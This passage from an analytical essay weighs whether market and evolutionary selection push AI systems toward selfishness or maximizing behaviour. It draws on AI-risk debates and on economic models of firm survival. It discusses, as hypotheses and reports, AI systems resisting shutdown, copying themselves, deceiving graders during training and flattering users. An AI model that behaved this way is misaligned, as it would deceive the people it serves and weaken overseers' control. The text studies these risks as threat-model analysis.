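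AI development is very different from the evolution of lions on several of these dimensions. Animals change by small steps and, with few exceptions, inherit their traits from one or two parents, whereas AI companies constantly borrow ideas from competitors and can replace a whole design at once. These differences matter for the argument about selfishness because, if a rival can copy an agent's skill at programming without copying its resistance to being switched off, the skill's success does not help the resistance spread.

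Boudry and Friederich argue that the most important difference from natural selection is that people with foresight direct the selection of AI systems. They compare it to domestication, in which people choose which variants to copy and by what standard. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes and regains that control. Dogs have competed for breeders' approval for thousands of years, and this ruthless selection made them docile because breeders don't let dogs that attack people have puppies.

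This is a strong objection to Hendrycks's second premise, because it shows that intense selection doesn't have to produce selfishness. His own example of web browsers supports it. Users rewarded speed and security, and decades of intense competition haven't produced a browser that acts to preserve itself.

But domestication produces only what the breeder wants. Boudry notes in the Human Progress essay that people bred some dogs, such as pit bulls, for aggression against other animals. An army could want an AI that is docile toward its officers and ruthless toward everyone else. A company may care about its customers' welfare only as far as it affects what they pay. Domestication therefore protects people only if they are the breeders, or if the breeders have good reason to care about them.

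Human supervision can also end. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision. Hendrycks describes how this could happen gradually, as people hand over more and more decisions until AI systems are developing the next generation. Such development could still involve a lot of foresight, and so be quite un-Darwinian, but the foresight would come from AI systems instead of people.

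### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the theoretical biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral.

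According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the three scientists expect selfish behavior to be the default in an ecosystem. One of their examples is Tierra, an experiment from around 1990 in which the ecologist Thomas Ray let short programs copy themselves inside a simulated computer. Soon there were parasites, which lacked the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbors' instead. Ray hadn't designed them or rewarded this behavior. Tierra is good evidence that selfishness can evolve in software when nobody controls the copying, but it doesn't show how close today's AI is to that situation.

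Boudry answered in PNAS that AI is domesticated and that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had exaggerated how near the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they respond that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. They argue that as AI becomes more complex, people will have to judge it by its outward behavior, and such tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

Suppose a model fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

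Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that this is probably true and "not without risk", but points out that dog breeders were in the same position. For thousands of years they selected dogs by how they looked and behaved, without knowing any genetics. The comparison shows that domestication can work without an understanding of the mechanism, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. Breeders could wait until a dog bit someone to learn that it was dangerous, because only one dog had the problem and they could stop breeding from it. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, and the first failure might be too large to learn from.

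The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it could give AI systems leverage over people. That leverage might help the systems gain the ability to replicate with variation, and so move them from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that a language model in use has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, since whether it is copied doesn't depend on whether the deception works. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive either, but its genes spread if the false eyes fool birds.

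Boudry is right about a single copy of a finished AI model answering a single question. But when an answer fools the grader during training, training makes similar answers more likely, and a model that impresses its testers is more likely to reach the market. These are the conditions of Harris's model, in which deception spreads while people are fully in control.

Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they say this is not yet a result of evolution. They want regulators to act before the danger is obvious, citing the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries avoided nuclear power. But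 he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so he and Müller's group disagree less about policy than about theory.

A ban of this kind requires a way to recognize the systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to check for five properties:

- whether the system can create copies or new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
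- whether it can vary them, for example by rewriting its own instructions
- whether something, such as engagement or market performance, selects among the results
- whether it has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots

The company that varies its customer-service instructions and keeps the five best versions has persistence, variation and selection, but it is a breeder because its staff do the copying. If it let the agents rewrite their own instructions and rent servers for the versions that earned the most, it would have all five properties, even though no single step looked like releasing AI into the wild. Rana and Singh would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry.

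### What selection acts on

Drexler questions whether AI development contains anything whose survival is at stake. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures". An animal that dies leaves no more descendants, so its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. A model's parameters are numbers in a file, which engineers keep if the model does its tasks well. The model doesn't have to do anything to preserve itself.

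Training also differs from evolution in that a step that makes a model worse still provides information that improves the next step, while an animal that dies contributes nothing further. Many AI products combine dozens of models that run for one task and then stop, so it is hard to say what would be trying to survive. Drexler concludes that the way developers now build AI doesn't produce a drive for self-preservation by default.

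This is convincing about training, but selection continues after training. Customers choose among finished products, and a product that is hard to leave will keep more of them. A company that keeps the versions with the highest renewal rates may select for products that are hard to leave, without giving any agent a wish to survive. Drexler allows that self-preserving behavior could arise in special circumstances, including when AI systems or companies pursue profit. He also mentions imitation, because language models learn from the writing of people, who want to survive.

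A goal could have the same effect without evolution. A system with the goal of finishing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish otherwise. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside, so their case against Hendrycks doesn't answer it. Drexler accepts it only for systems that act on long-term goals, so the argument depends on the claim that AI systems will have such goals.

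Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is on those who think capable AI will be dangerously autonomous. He says they have to show that this holds for all sufficiently capable systems, while he has to show only that some capable designs remain under control. That is a good reply to someone who thinks safe designs are impossible, but a poor one to the competition argument, according to which safe designs exist but will be outcompeted. To answer that argument, Drexler would have to show that controllable designs also succeed in markets and in war.

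Drexler still thinks selection is dangerous. Like domestic animals, AI systems are selected to be useful and pleasing to people, and he worries that they will become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want. Social media algorithms have already spread addiction and polarization in this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise describes AI as selected for submissiveness and flattery. It dismisses the fear that AI will want to dominate humanity, and is more concerned about chatbots that agree with people's delusions and encourage them to go further.

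Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject Hendrycks's diagnosis in the title of their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which reports an experiment that evolves the prompts of language models, cites their paper. Flattery is a simple example of a danger that doesn't require selfishness in the everyday sense, because a chatbot's habit of flattering users can spread even if the chatbot is docile and its developers could easily switch it off.

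## When competition produces maximizing behavior

Selection can spread a trait without bringing it near a maximum. In the Price equation example, autonomous agents leveled off at 40% of the population because designers kept removing the trait. Even a variant that replaces all the others may be only the best of the few that people tried. The claim that competition produces maximizers requires much more, because a maximizer has to pick the best option in very different situations.

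In the 1950s and 1960s, economists debated whether competition makes firms maximize profit. The conditions they worked out for when it does apply to any kind of selection, so they can also be used to test claims about software.

### Profit, luck and actual rivals

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, begins by arguing that "maximizing profit" has no clear meaning when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible profits and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose a new cake could bring a bakery anything from a loss of €20,000 to a gain of €60,000, while a new bread would earn between €10,000 and €20,000. The cake has the higher average, but the bread is safer. A baker can sensibly prefer either one, but Alchian thinks it is nonsense to ask which one maximizes profit.

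Alchian therefore looked at results instead of motives. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners were trying to do. The profits only have to be positive, not the largest possible, and for that a firm needs to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

He imagines thousands of travelers driving out of Chicago, each on a road picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that only the drivers on it will still be moving after a while. Those drivers were lucky, though they may look farsighted. If the gasoline is moved to another road, some of the stranded drivers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver has changed roads.

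A long record of success doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. So you would need to know how many companies started out before crediting a century-old one with good judgment. Similarly, if ten thousand people each launched an AI agent to trade stocks, one agent's profitable year wouldn't show that it was skilled.

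Alchian still thought economists could predict a lot. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor and more machinery now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up using less labor, even though no firm has adjusted anything. But economists can predict only the direction of the change this way. Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on what they would have done with perfect foresight.

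He thought real firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others rather than acting at random, and he suggested that customs such as a standard markup began as imitations of somebody's success. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. A firm that copies imperfectly sometimes hits on something better.

Firms also learn by trial and error, but Alchian pointed out that this leads to the best action only under demanding conditions. Firms must be able to tell whether each trial succeeded, and there must be a path to the best action on which every step is an improvement. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. Trials are also hard to judge in a changing environment, because a firm that changes its price can't see what the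 old price would have earned under the new conditions. Alchian thought the available evidence was "overwhelmingly unfavorable" to the idea that business meets these conditions.

Software developers have an advantage in that they can test two versions of an agent on randomly chosen customers on the same day, so a changing market doesn't spoil the comparison. But they still face the grasshopper's problem. If an agent's instructions involve 20 yes-or-no choices that don't affect one another, 20 comparisons are enough to find the best instructions. If the choices do affect one another, the best could be any of 1,048,576 combinations, and a developer who changes one choice at a time can get stuck on a version that no single change improves.

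### Friedman's stronger claim

In a 1953 essay on method, Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they were rationally maximizing their expected returns and knew everything they needed to succeed. He knew that managers don't solve the equations in economics textbooks. But he argued that a firm whose decisions happen to match maximization will prosper and expand, while one whose decisions don't will lose resources and need outside money to stay open. He therefore thought it didn't matter whether the decisions came from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot".

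*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) describes Alchian's arguments as similar to Friedman's. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, calls Alchian's version much milder, because he claimed only that selection leads to relatively better results. Alchian's article supports the milder reading. He complained that people had confused positive profits with maximized profits. The two would be the same under perfect competition, but he called that assumption very implausible.

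Friedman defended his claim by comparing it to the formula for falling bodies, which ignores air resistance and so works well for a ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. He accepted that specifying where a theory works is an essential part of the theory. For his claim about firms, however, he said only that it held in a wide range of circumstances.

He considered another argument more important than selection. Economists had applied the assumption of maximizing firms to countless specific problems, and he thought its predictions had held up. The assumption that AI systems are maximizers has no comparable record, so the competition argument has to rely on selection alone. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, wrote that the claim about selection had generally served as an "informal auxiliary defence, or crutch" for theories based on optimization. A loose argument may be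 good enough as extra support for a theory that people trust for other reasons, but it is much less adequate as the main reason to expect AI systems to be maximizers.

### Which rules last

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter took up a question Friedman had left open, which was what would have to be true for selection to produce the behavior of profit-maximizing firms. He later developed an alternative theory with Richard Nelson. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) treats a firm as a set of capabilities and decision rules, together with ways of searching for better ones. Profitable firms tend to drive out the others, but the theory doesn't assume that the industry has reached an equilibrium.

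Competition can produce maximizing behavior only if a maximizing variant exists. Selection among forty pricing habits can find the best of the forty, but if all of them are poor, the winner will be poor too. Alchian made the same point when he wrote that "what really counts is the various actions actually tried". In an AI market, intense competition between agents that all stop at "good enough" will favor the best of them, but it won't produce a maximizer unless a person or some process of variation creates one.

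The successful rule also has to persist, which is a problem for Friedman's "random chance". Suppose a firm sets its price by tossing a coin every year. If it happens to pick the right price this year, it will make money and expand, but next year the larger firm will be as likely as any other to get the price wrong. Alchian's travelers avoid this problem because each one picks a road at random and then stays on it. If they picked a new road every hour, no traveler would be likely to keep access to the gas stations for long.

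Whatever made a firm or AI system successful must also persist when others copy it. A rival may copy a successful firm's prices, offices or slogans but miss the cause of its success. Copying a file is more reliable, although a company can copy an agent's instructions exactly and then use them with a different model, where they work differently.

Success must also lead to growth. The best pizzeria in a city may belong to someone who wants to run only one. It will make a profit every year and survive, as Alchian's criterion requires, but its methods won't spread unless its owner expands or others copy them. Blume and Easley credit Winter and Nelson with the version of the selection argument in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so profit maximizers grow fastest. In another version, investors identify profitable firms and fund them.

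Winter's last requirement is the easiest to overlook. Nelson and Winter observed that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change with market conditions, and a rule's own success can cause the change. A trader who buys undervalued shares does well while few others do the same. As the trader's fund grows and imitators appear, their purchases raise the prices of those shares, so the rule earns less and may fall behind one that did worse at the start.

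Selection also can't distinguish between rules that lead to the same behavior. Suppose three bakeries in similar neighborhoods each sell 600 − 100*p* loaves a day at a price of *p* euros, and a loaf costs €2 to make. The daily profit is

(*p* − 2) × (600 − 100*p*),

which is highest at a price of €4, when a bakery sells 200 loaves and earns €400. One baker calculates this. Another always doubles the cost, and a third always adds €2 to it. All three charge €4 and earn €400, so competition gives none of them an advantage.

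Then the cost rises to €3. The baker who calculates charges €4.50 and earns €225 a day. The one who adds €2 charges €5 and still earns €200. The one who doubles the cost charges €6 and sells nothing. Years of success at the old cost didn't show which baker was a maximizer, and an AI agent's record on familiar tasks likewise doesn't show whether it is one. Selection will favor the calculating baker only if costs change often enough to matter and the benefit of calculating outweighs the resources it uses.

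In *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, Winter (1971) also proves that a competitive industry of satisficing firms can reach the equilibrium that standard theory predicts for maximizing firms, given enough search for new rules. A satisficing firm keeps a rule while it is profitable and looks for another when it stops being profitable. So if a market of AI agents had the prices that maximizers would produce, this wouldn't show that any of the agents was a maximizer. The danger that people see in a maximizer, such as its willingness to use unforeseen means, comes from the individual system, not from market prices.

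### Modeling the competition itself

Tjalling Koopmans made a more general objection in 1957. If economists believe in profit maximization because competition punishes firms that depart from it, he wrote, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization". That is, they should include competition in the theory and work out its effects, since it implies maximization only in certain circumstances.

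Predictions can differ a lot depending on whether competitors maximize or selection removes those who don't. When the cost of making a loaf rises in a town of maximizing bakers, every price changes the next morning. In a town that relies on selection, prices finish adjusting only after the bakers who charge double their costs run out of money, which could take months. Until then, those bakers' prices are wrong, their customers have to go elsewhere, and a forecast that assumed maximizers would be wrong, even if the two towns eventually end up the same.

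When successful firms expand, they change prices, and the new prices can make other firms successful, so the process can cycle. Blume and Easley later confirmed that Koopmans was right to worry about this, with a model in which only maximizers survive but the market can still fail to settle down.

Tyler Cowen asked for the same kind of work in April 2023, in a Marginal Revolution post on Hendrycks's paper about natural selection and AI. In the post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!*, Cowen pointed out that economics and evolutionary biology are both full of formal models, and wondered why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without one. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%.

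Cowen wanted any model to include the fact that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first. He wrote that he doesn't look for ruthless employees himself, but allowed that some people might choose a ruthless AI, perhaps in finance. He also wanted models to include the fact that people can offer AIs contracts that reward good results, as employers do with human staff. He suggested that such contracts might work perfectly if AIs don't mind risk. AIs that do mind risk will put in less effort than their owners would like, and people will stop investing in them if they stop working altogether.

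The point about copying is sound and applies to the maximizing claim as much as to selfishness. If users reward agents that stop when the work is good enough, selection will favor satisficers. But a model that included this selection by users wouldn't necessarily be reassuring, since pleasing people can involve deceiving them, as in Harris's model.

Contracts are a weaker safeguard. A bonus works on an employee who wants money and can't just take it. An AI system without lasting goals has no use for a bonus, and a very capable one with goals might find an easier way to get what the contract offers. Cowen's suggestion therefore assumes an agent that is goal-directed but still unable to get around its employer, and a model would have to include how long that situation lasts.

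Koopmans and Cowen both put the burden of explanation on people who infer maximizing behavior from competition. That seems a fair requirement for a forecast, but the lack of a model isn't evidence that AI will be safe. Someone who expects competition to produce modest, obedient systems also needs to explain who copies what and why.

### The six conditions

Taken together, these arguments give six conditions under which competition would leave AI systems that behave as maximizers:

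1. Variety: at least one of the competing variants behaves as a maximizer, or very nearly.
2. Inheritance: a variant keeps its way of deciding from one period to the next, and its copies and imitators decide in the same way.
3. Growth from success: variants that do better on the objective gain share, instead of merely staying in business.
4. Stable ranking: the maximizing variant stays ahead when prices, rivals and tasks change, including when its own growth changes them.
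5. Enough strength and time: its advantage is large enough, compared with luck, to settle the outcome before the contest ends.
6. An explicit model: whoever makes the argument specifies what varies, who copies it and what makes it grow, and works out where the process leads.

Lewontin's conditions are enough for a population to change, but they don't determine where it ends up. The first five conditions here are about the world, while the demand for a model is about whether the argument justifies its conclusion. A market might push AI systems toward maximizing even if nobody has modeled it, but without a model nobody has a good reason to be confident about the result.

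The conditions also have to hold for the same unit of selection. The growth of profitable companies favors maximizing software only if the software made them profitable and they keep it as they grow. The objective depends on what the process rewards. A process that rewards subscription renewals could at most produce systems that behave as if they maximized renewals, which is different from maximizing the customer's welfare or the system's own power.

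If a condition fails, selection no longer supports the claim that competition produces maximizers. A developer might still build one deliberately because they foresee an advantage in it. The conditions can also be partly met. For example, if a market contains no exact maximizer but several close approximations, selection could still favor the closest one, which may be worrying enough.

### How long selection takes

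A short calculation shows how much strength and time selection needs. Suppose two kinds of agent compete, and each quarter the number of users of the better kind grows by a factor *g*₁ and that of the other kind by a factor *g*₂. If the better kind has a share *s* of the market, its odds are *s*/(1 − *s*). After *n* quarters,

odds = starting odds × (*g*₁/*g*₂)*ⁿ*.

Only the ratio of the growth factors matters. If one kind grows by 26% a quarter and the other by 20%, the ratio is 1.26/1.20, or 1.05, an advantage of 5%. The result is the same as if the first grew by 5% and the other did not grow.

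A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and half the market means odds of 1 to 1. The number of quarters it takes to get from one to the other is therefore log 99 divided by the logarithm of the ratio. Starting from 1%, the better kind does as follows:

| Advantage per quarter | Share after 8 quarters | Share after 20 quarters | Quarters to reach half the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 2.6% | about 94 |
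| 20% | 4.2% | 27.9% | about 25 |
| 50% | 20.6% | 97.1% | about 11 |

A variant that starts with 1% of the market and has a 5% advantage takes more than 23 years to reach half the market, and just as long again to reach 99%. With a 50% advantage, it reaches half in less than three years. The size of the advantage matters much more than how rare the variant is at the start. With a 5% advantage, starting at 0.01% instead of 1% only doubles the time to reach half the market, to about 47 years.

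Weak selection is slow, and luck makes it less reliable. Suppose the better kind has a 5% advantage each quarter, but random events typically move the ratio up or down by about 20% in a quarter. After two years, the better kind has about a one-in-four chance of having a smaller share than it started with, and developers who judge it by those two years may well drop it. After 94 quarters the chance is only about 1%, if luck in one quarter doesn't affect luck in the next.

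Real luck is often less regular. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which good luck tends to continue and is occasionally extreme. Over time, very good results become more likely to reflect luck than skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. The same introduction describes Carroll and Harrison's models of competition between organizations, which took a very long time to settle. Weaker strategies often survived in these models if they had become established enough early on.

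A changing ranking can stop selection altogether. Suppose the advantage switches between the two kinds of agent every eight quarters. With a 5% advantage per quarter, the variant that starts at 1% of the market rises to 1.5% in two years and is back at 1% two years later. With a 50% advantage, it rises to 20.6% before it falls back. It would need an advantage of about 78% to reach half the market before the first reversal. Asymmetrical reversals can also cause long delays. If the variant gains 5% per quarter for two years and then loses 3% per quarter for two years, it takes about 118 years to reach half the market for the first time.

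Reversals can also favor a kind of agent that is never the best at any given time. Suppose one kind grows by 50% a quarter for two years and then shrinks by 40% a quarter for two years, while another does the opposite. Each grows by an average of 5% a quarter but shrinks to 43% of its original size over the four years, because each pair of good and bad quarters multiplies its size by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A third kind that keeps its users without adding any will overtake both, although one of the others does better in every quarter. An observer who had named quarterly growth as the objective would have to call the third kind a satisficer, while one who had named long-run growth could call it the best of the three.

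But frequent change could also make a real maximizer worthwhile. A system that worked out the best approach again each quarter could grow in both halves of the cycle. Even if the extra work reduced its growth from 50% to 40% a quarter, it would go from 1% to half the market in about 14 quarters when competing against the kind that only keeps its users. This assumes that it recognizes each reversal at once. If it took four quarters to notice, it would spend half its time on the wrong approach and shrink just as the specialists do.

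## Who survives in economic models and in ordinary markets

Those calculations fixed each kind of agent's growth rate in advance. In a market, growth depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms have already grown. Economists have since built this feedback into formal models, as Koopmans asked. Profit maximizers take over in some of these models and disappear in others, and which happens usually depends on one or two assumptions.

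### Growing from retained profits

In their 2002 model, Blume and Easley start with firms that can't raise outside money. Each firm has one owner, who can't invest in anything else. The firm buys inputs, sells its output one period later, and grows only from retained earnings, the revenue its owner leaves in it.

If two owners are equally patient, and one firm maximizes profit while the other keeps earning a lower return, the second firm's share of all capital falls to zero, provided it doesn't become more profitable per euro as it grows. The result is close to what Friedman claimed, but it depends on the owners being equally patient. Suppose a maximizing firm earns 10% a year and its owner leaves 90% of the revenue in it. Its capital shrinks by 1% a year, because 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. A rival that earns only 8%, but whose owner leaves in 95%, grows by 2.6% a year. If the two firms start out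 equal, the rival is about twice as large after 20 years.

Even a market with nothing but maximizers may never settle down. Blume and Easley give an example with two firms that each make mostly one of two goods. Suppose the goods are sausages and buns, which people want in pairs. If the sausage maker is too large, it makes too many sausages, their price collapses, and the firm loses money. The bun maker makes a large profit, expands, and produces too many buns in the next period. These swings die out if customers don't care much about the proportions, but otherwise they continue forever, sometimes without any regular pattern.

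Their next example, which is worse for the selection argument, adds two less efficient firms that make a more even mix of sausages and buns. From one unit of input, one specialist makes 1 sausage and 0.1 buns, and the other makes 0.05 sausages and 1 bun. One of the new firms makes 0.3 sausages and 0.7 buns. The specialists could make 0.3 sausages and 0.76 buns by sharing the unit in the right proportion, so the new firm is wasteful. Yet if customers insist strongly enough on buying sausages and buns in pairs, both specialists go out of business and the two wasteful firms survive. This can happen even if the specialists are the only profit maximizers of the four. The specialists would win if they merged, because a single owner would divide the input between them sensibly, but the market doesn't coordinate them.

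Maximizers do better when each firm is too small to affect prices. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, models an industry in which no firm tries to maximize anything. One firm enters each period, whether or not entry is profitable. It picks its output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated losses exceed its accumulated profits.

Luo proves that if firms are tiny, entry is cheap and enough time passes, the survivors are almost certain to be firms that happen to produce close to the most profitable amount. They also have the best technology and the most favorable demand. This is one of the strongest results in favor of as-if maximization, but it depends on an endless supply of newcomers that try every level of output. Eventually some of them happen on the right level, and they crowd the market until no other kind of firm can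 cover its costs. A market with a handful of competitors, each trying a few designs, falls far short of that endless supply.

Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) that when a firm has few competitors, and so has market power, it can also win by giving up some profit to hurt its rivals more than itself. Suppose two bakeries share a town, a loaf costs €1 to make, and the price is €10 minus €1 for every hundred loaves they bake in total each day. If each bakes 300 loaves a day, the price is €4 and each makes a daily profit of €900. Neither can increase its profit by changing only its own output.

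Now suppose one of them bakes 400 loaves. The price falls to €3, so it earns €800 and its rival earns €600. If each has to pay €700 a day in rent, the rival goes out of business. The rival's most profitable reply would be to cut back to 250 loaves, but it would still earn only €625. In a city with a thousand bakeries, a hundred extra loaves would barely change the price, and the aggressive baker would lose money without noticeably harming anyone else.

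### Investors who disagree

Friedman expected a firm that strayed from maximization to need outside money. Capital markets supply that money, so much depends on what investors believe. If all investors forecast correctly, nobody funds a firm that would earn less than it could, and the firm never opens. Blume and Easley point out that no real selection happens in this case, because investors use foresight, in the sense used earlier, to choose the right firms from the start.

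When investors disagree, a badly run firm can survive for as long as its backers have money. Blume and Easley add a third technology to the sausage-and-bun economy. From the same input, it makes only 80% as much as the bun maker. One investor forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were well informed. The other is mistaken and always puts an eighth of his money into the inferior technology and the rest into sausages.

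The mistaken investor goes broke only if the well-informed one starts with more than 99.9% of all the wealth. Otherwise the well-informed investor's share eventually stays between roughly 38% and 71%, and the inferior firm stays open. This happens because the well-informed investor's forecasts would be right if everyone in the market were well informed, but the other investor is not. When the two together put too little into buns and too much into sausages, or the reverse, prices move away from those forecasts.

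An investor who could also predict other people's mistakes would do better, and in some of Blume and Easley's examples he would take over the market. They consider this too much to assume, since he would need to know exactly how everyone else would be wrong. Their result shows only that competition for capital doesn't guarantee the removal of bad firms, not that such firms usually find patient backers. The distinction matters for AI developers that depend on outside money.

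### Payouts and survival

A firm's owners want it to pay them, but every payment leaves it with less money to cover losses. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, study a firm whose earnings vary randomly around an average. Its owner can withdraw money at any time, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of all withdrawals, with later withdrawals counting for less.

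The policy that maximizes this total puts a ceiling on the firm's capital. The owner immediately takes out anything above the ceiling and takes nothing otherwise. Extra capital becomes less useful as the firm accumulates it, until a euro kept in the firm is worth less than a euro paid to the owner. But a firm that never keeps more than a fixed amount will sooner or later have a run of losses long enough to ruin it, so every firm that maximizes expected payouts eventually fails.

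A more cautious firm may last forever. If it earns *m* a year on average, pays out a constant *w* that is less than *m*, starts with capital *y*, and has earnings with variance *s*, its chance of never failing is

1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*).

Suppose a firm starts with €5 million and earns an average of €1 million a year, though its earnings in any given year typically differ from that average by about €1 million. If it pays out €800,000 a year, it has an 86% chance of surviving forever. At €900,000 a year the chance is 63%, and if it pays out the full million, it is certain to fail eventually.

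Investors will still fund cautious firms if the firms are productive enough. For example, an entrepreneur whose project could return 12% when investors would accept 8% can leave some of the difference in the firm. Dutta and Radner find one exception, which is that investors would fund only profit maximizers if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If copying took any time at all, investors would fund cautious firms too. Software is closer to this exception than a factory is, although a copied program still needs computers and customers.

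However, "eventually" can be a long time. Suppose that every year ten maximizing firms open, which last 50 years on average, along with two cautious firms that never fail. The number of maximizers will level off at about 500, while the number of cautious firms will grow by two a year, so cautious firms will become the majority only after 250 years. Dutta and Radner's result therefore applies more to very old firms than to a typical firm today.

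The firms that survive needn't be good for their owners either. In the version of the model with fixed investment opportunities, a firm has the best chance of surviving if it never pays its owner anything. Selection for survival alone would therefore favor firms that hoard money at their owners' expense, which roughly parallels the selfishness claim. Owners can resist, for instance by backing a takeover. Dutta and Radner think the threat of a takeover could limit hoarding but not necessarily end it, because takeovers are expensive.

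### What a successful gambler maximizes

A gambler faces a simpler version of the choice between expected gain and survival. Suppose you can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on an event that has a 60% chance of happening. Each euro you stake returns €1.20 on average, so you maximize your expected wealth by staking everything every time. After ten bets, your expected wealth is 6.2 times your starting wealth. But you have money left only if you win all ten, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

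If you instead stake the same fraction *f* of your wealth each time, its long-run growth rate per bet is

0.6 × log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 × log(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* is 0.2. Starting with €100, different stakes give the following results:

| Stake | Expected wealth after 10 bets | Wealth after 100 bets with 60 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €122 | €450 |
| 20% | €148 | €749 |
| 40% | €216 | €78 |
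| 100% | €619 | €0 |

Someone who stakes 40% has higher expected wealth than someone who stakes 20%, but almost certainly ends up with less. The Kelly rule is to choose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest.

In a financial market the odds depend on what everyone else buys, but a similar result holds. Blume and Easley proved it in 1992 and summarize it in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Suppose all investors save the same share of their wealth, and one of them divides his savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities. That investor ends up owning everything. He behaves as if he were maximizing the expected logarithm of his wealth, even if he is only following a rule of thumb. A perfectly rational investor with a different attitude to risk can lose to someone whose rule can't be explained as maximizing anything.

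This gives the competition argument some support, because the market selects for a kind of maximizer. But the argument must be made with the right objective. Someone who expected the market to favor maximizers of expected wealth would wrongly predict that gamblers who stake everything survive.

That gambler can look very successful for a while. Suppose a million people start with €1 each and stake everything they have on every bet, while another million start with €1 and stake 20% of their money each time. Each person's bets are independent of everyone else's. After ten bets, only about 6,000 of the bold gamblers have any money, but they have €1,024 each. As a group they hold about €6.2 million, while the careful group holds about €1.5 million. After 40 bets, the chance that even one bold gambler still has money is about 1 in 750.

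Economists have had much the same disagreement about overconfident investors. In 1991, Bradford DeLong and three colleagues argued that most such investors might lose ground while a lucky few grew rich enough to increase the whole group's share. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply that this can happen only with an infinite number of investors, because in any real market there are eventually no lucky ones left. They are right about the long run, but a contest that ended after ten rounds could still leave most of the money with reckless players.

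### Accurate beliefs and patience

The results are more favorable to selection when investors can choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, shows that if such investors are equally patient, those who predict accurately become the most prosperous and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend this to complete markets, where people can trade on every event that might affect them, and find that only beliefs and patience determine who survives.

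Trade drives out investors who misjudge probabilities. If you are sure that it won't rain this year, you will gladly sell me the right to be paid if it does, and you will use the money to buy claims that pay out if the year is dry. If you are wrong often enough, your wealth ends up with people who judged the chances better.

For a simple economy in which the same chances apply every period, Blume and Easley give each investor a survival index:

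index = log *β* − Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*).

Here *β* is the investor's patience, the weight she gives next year's consumption relative to this year's. For each possible outcome, *p* is the true probability and *q* is the one she assigns. The sum is zero if her beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

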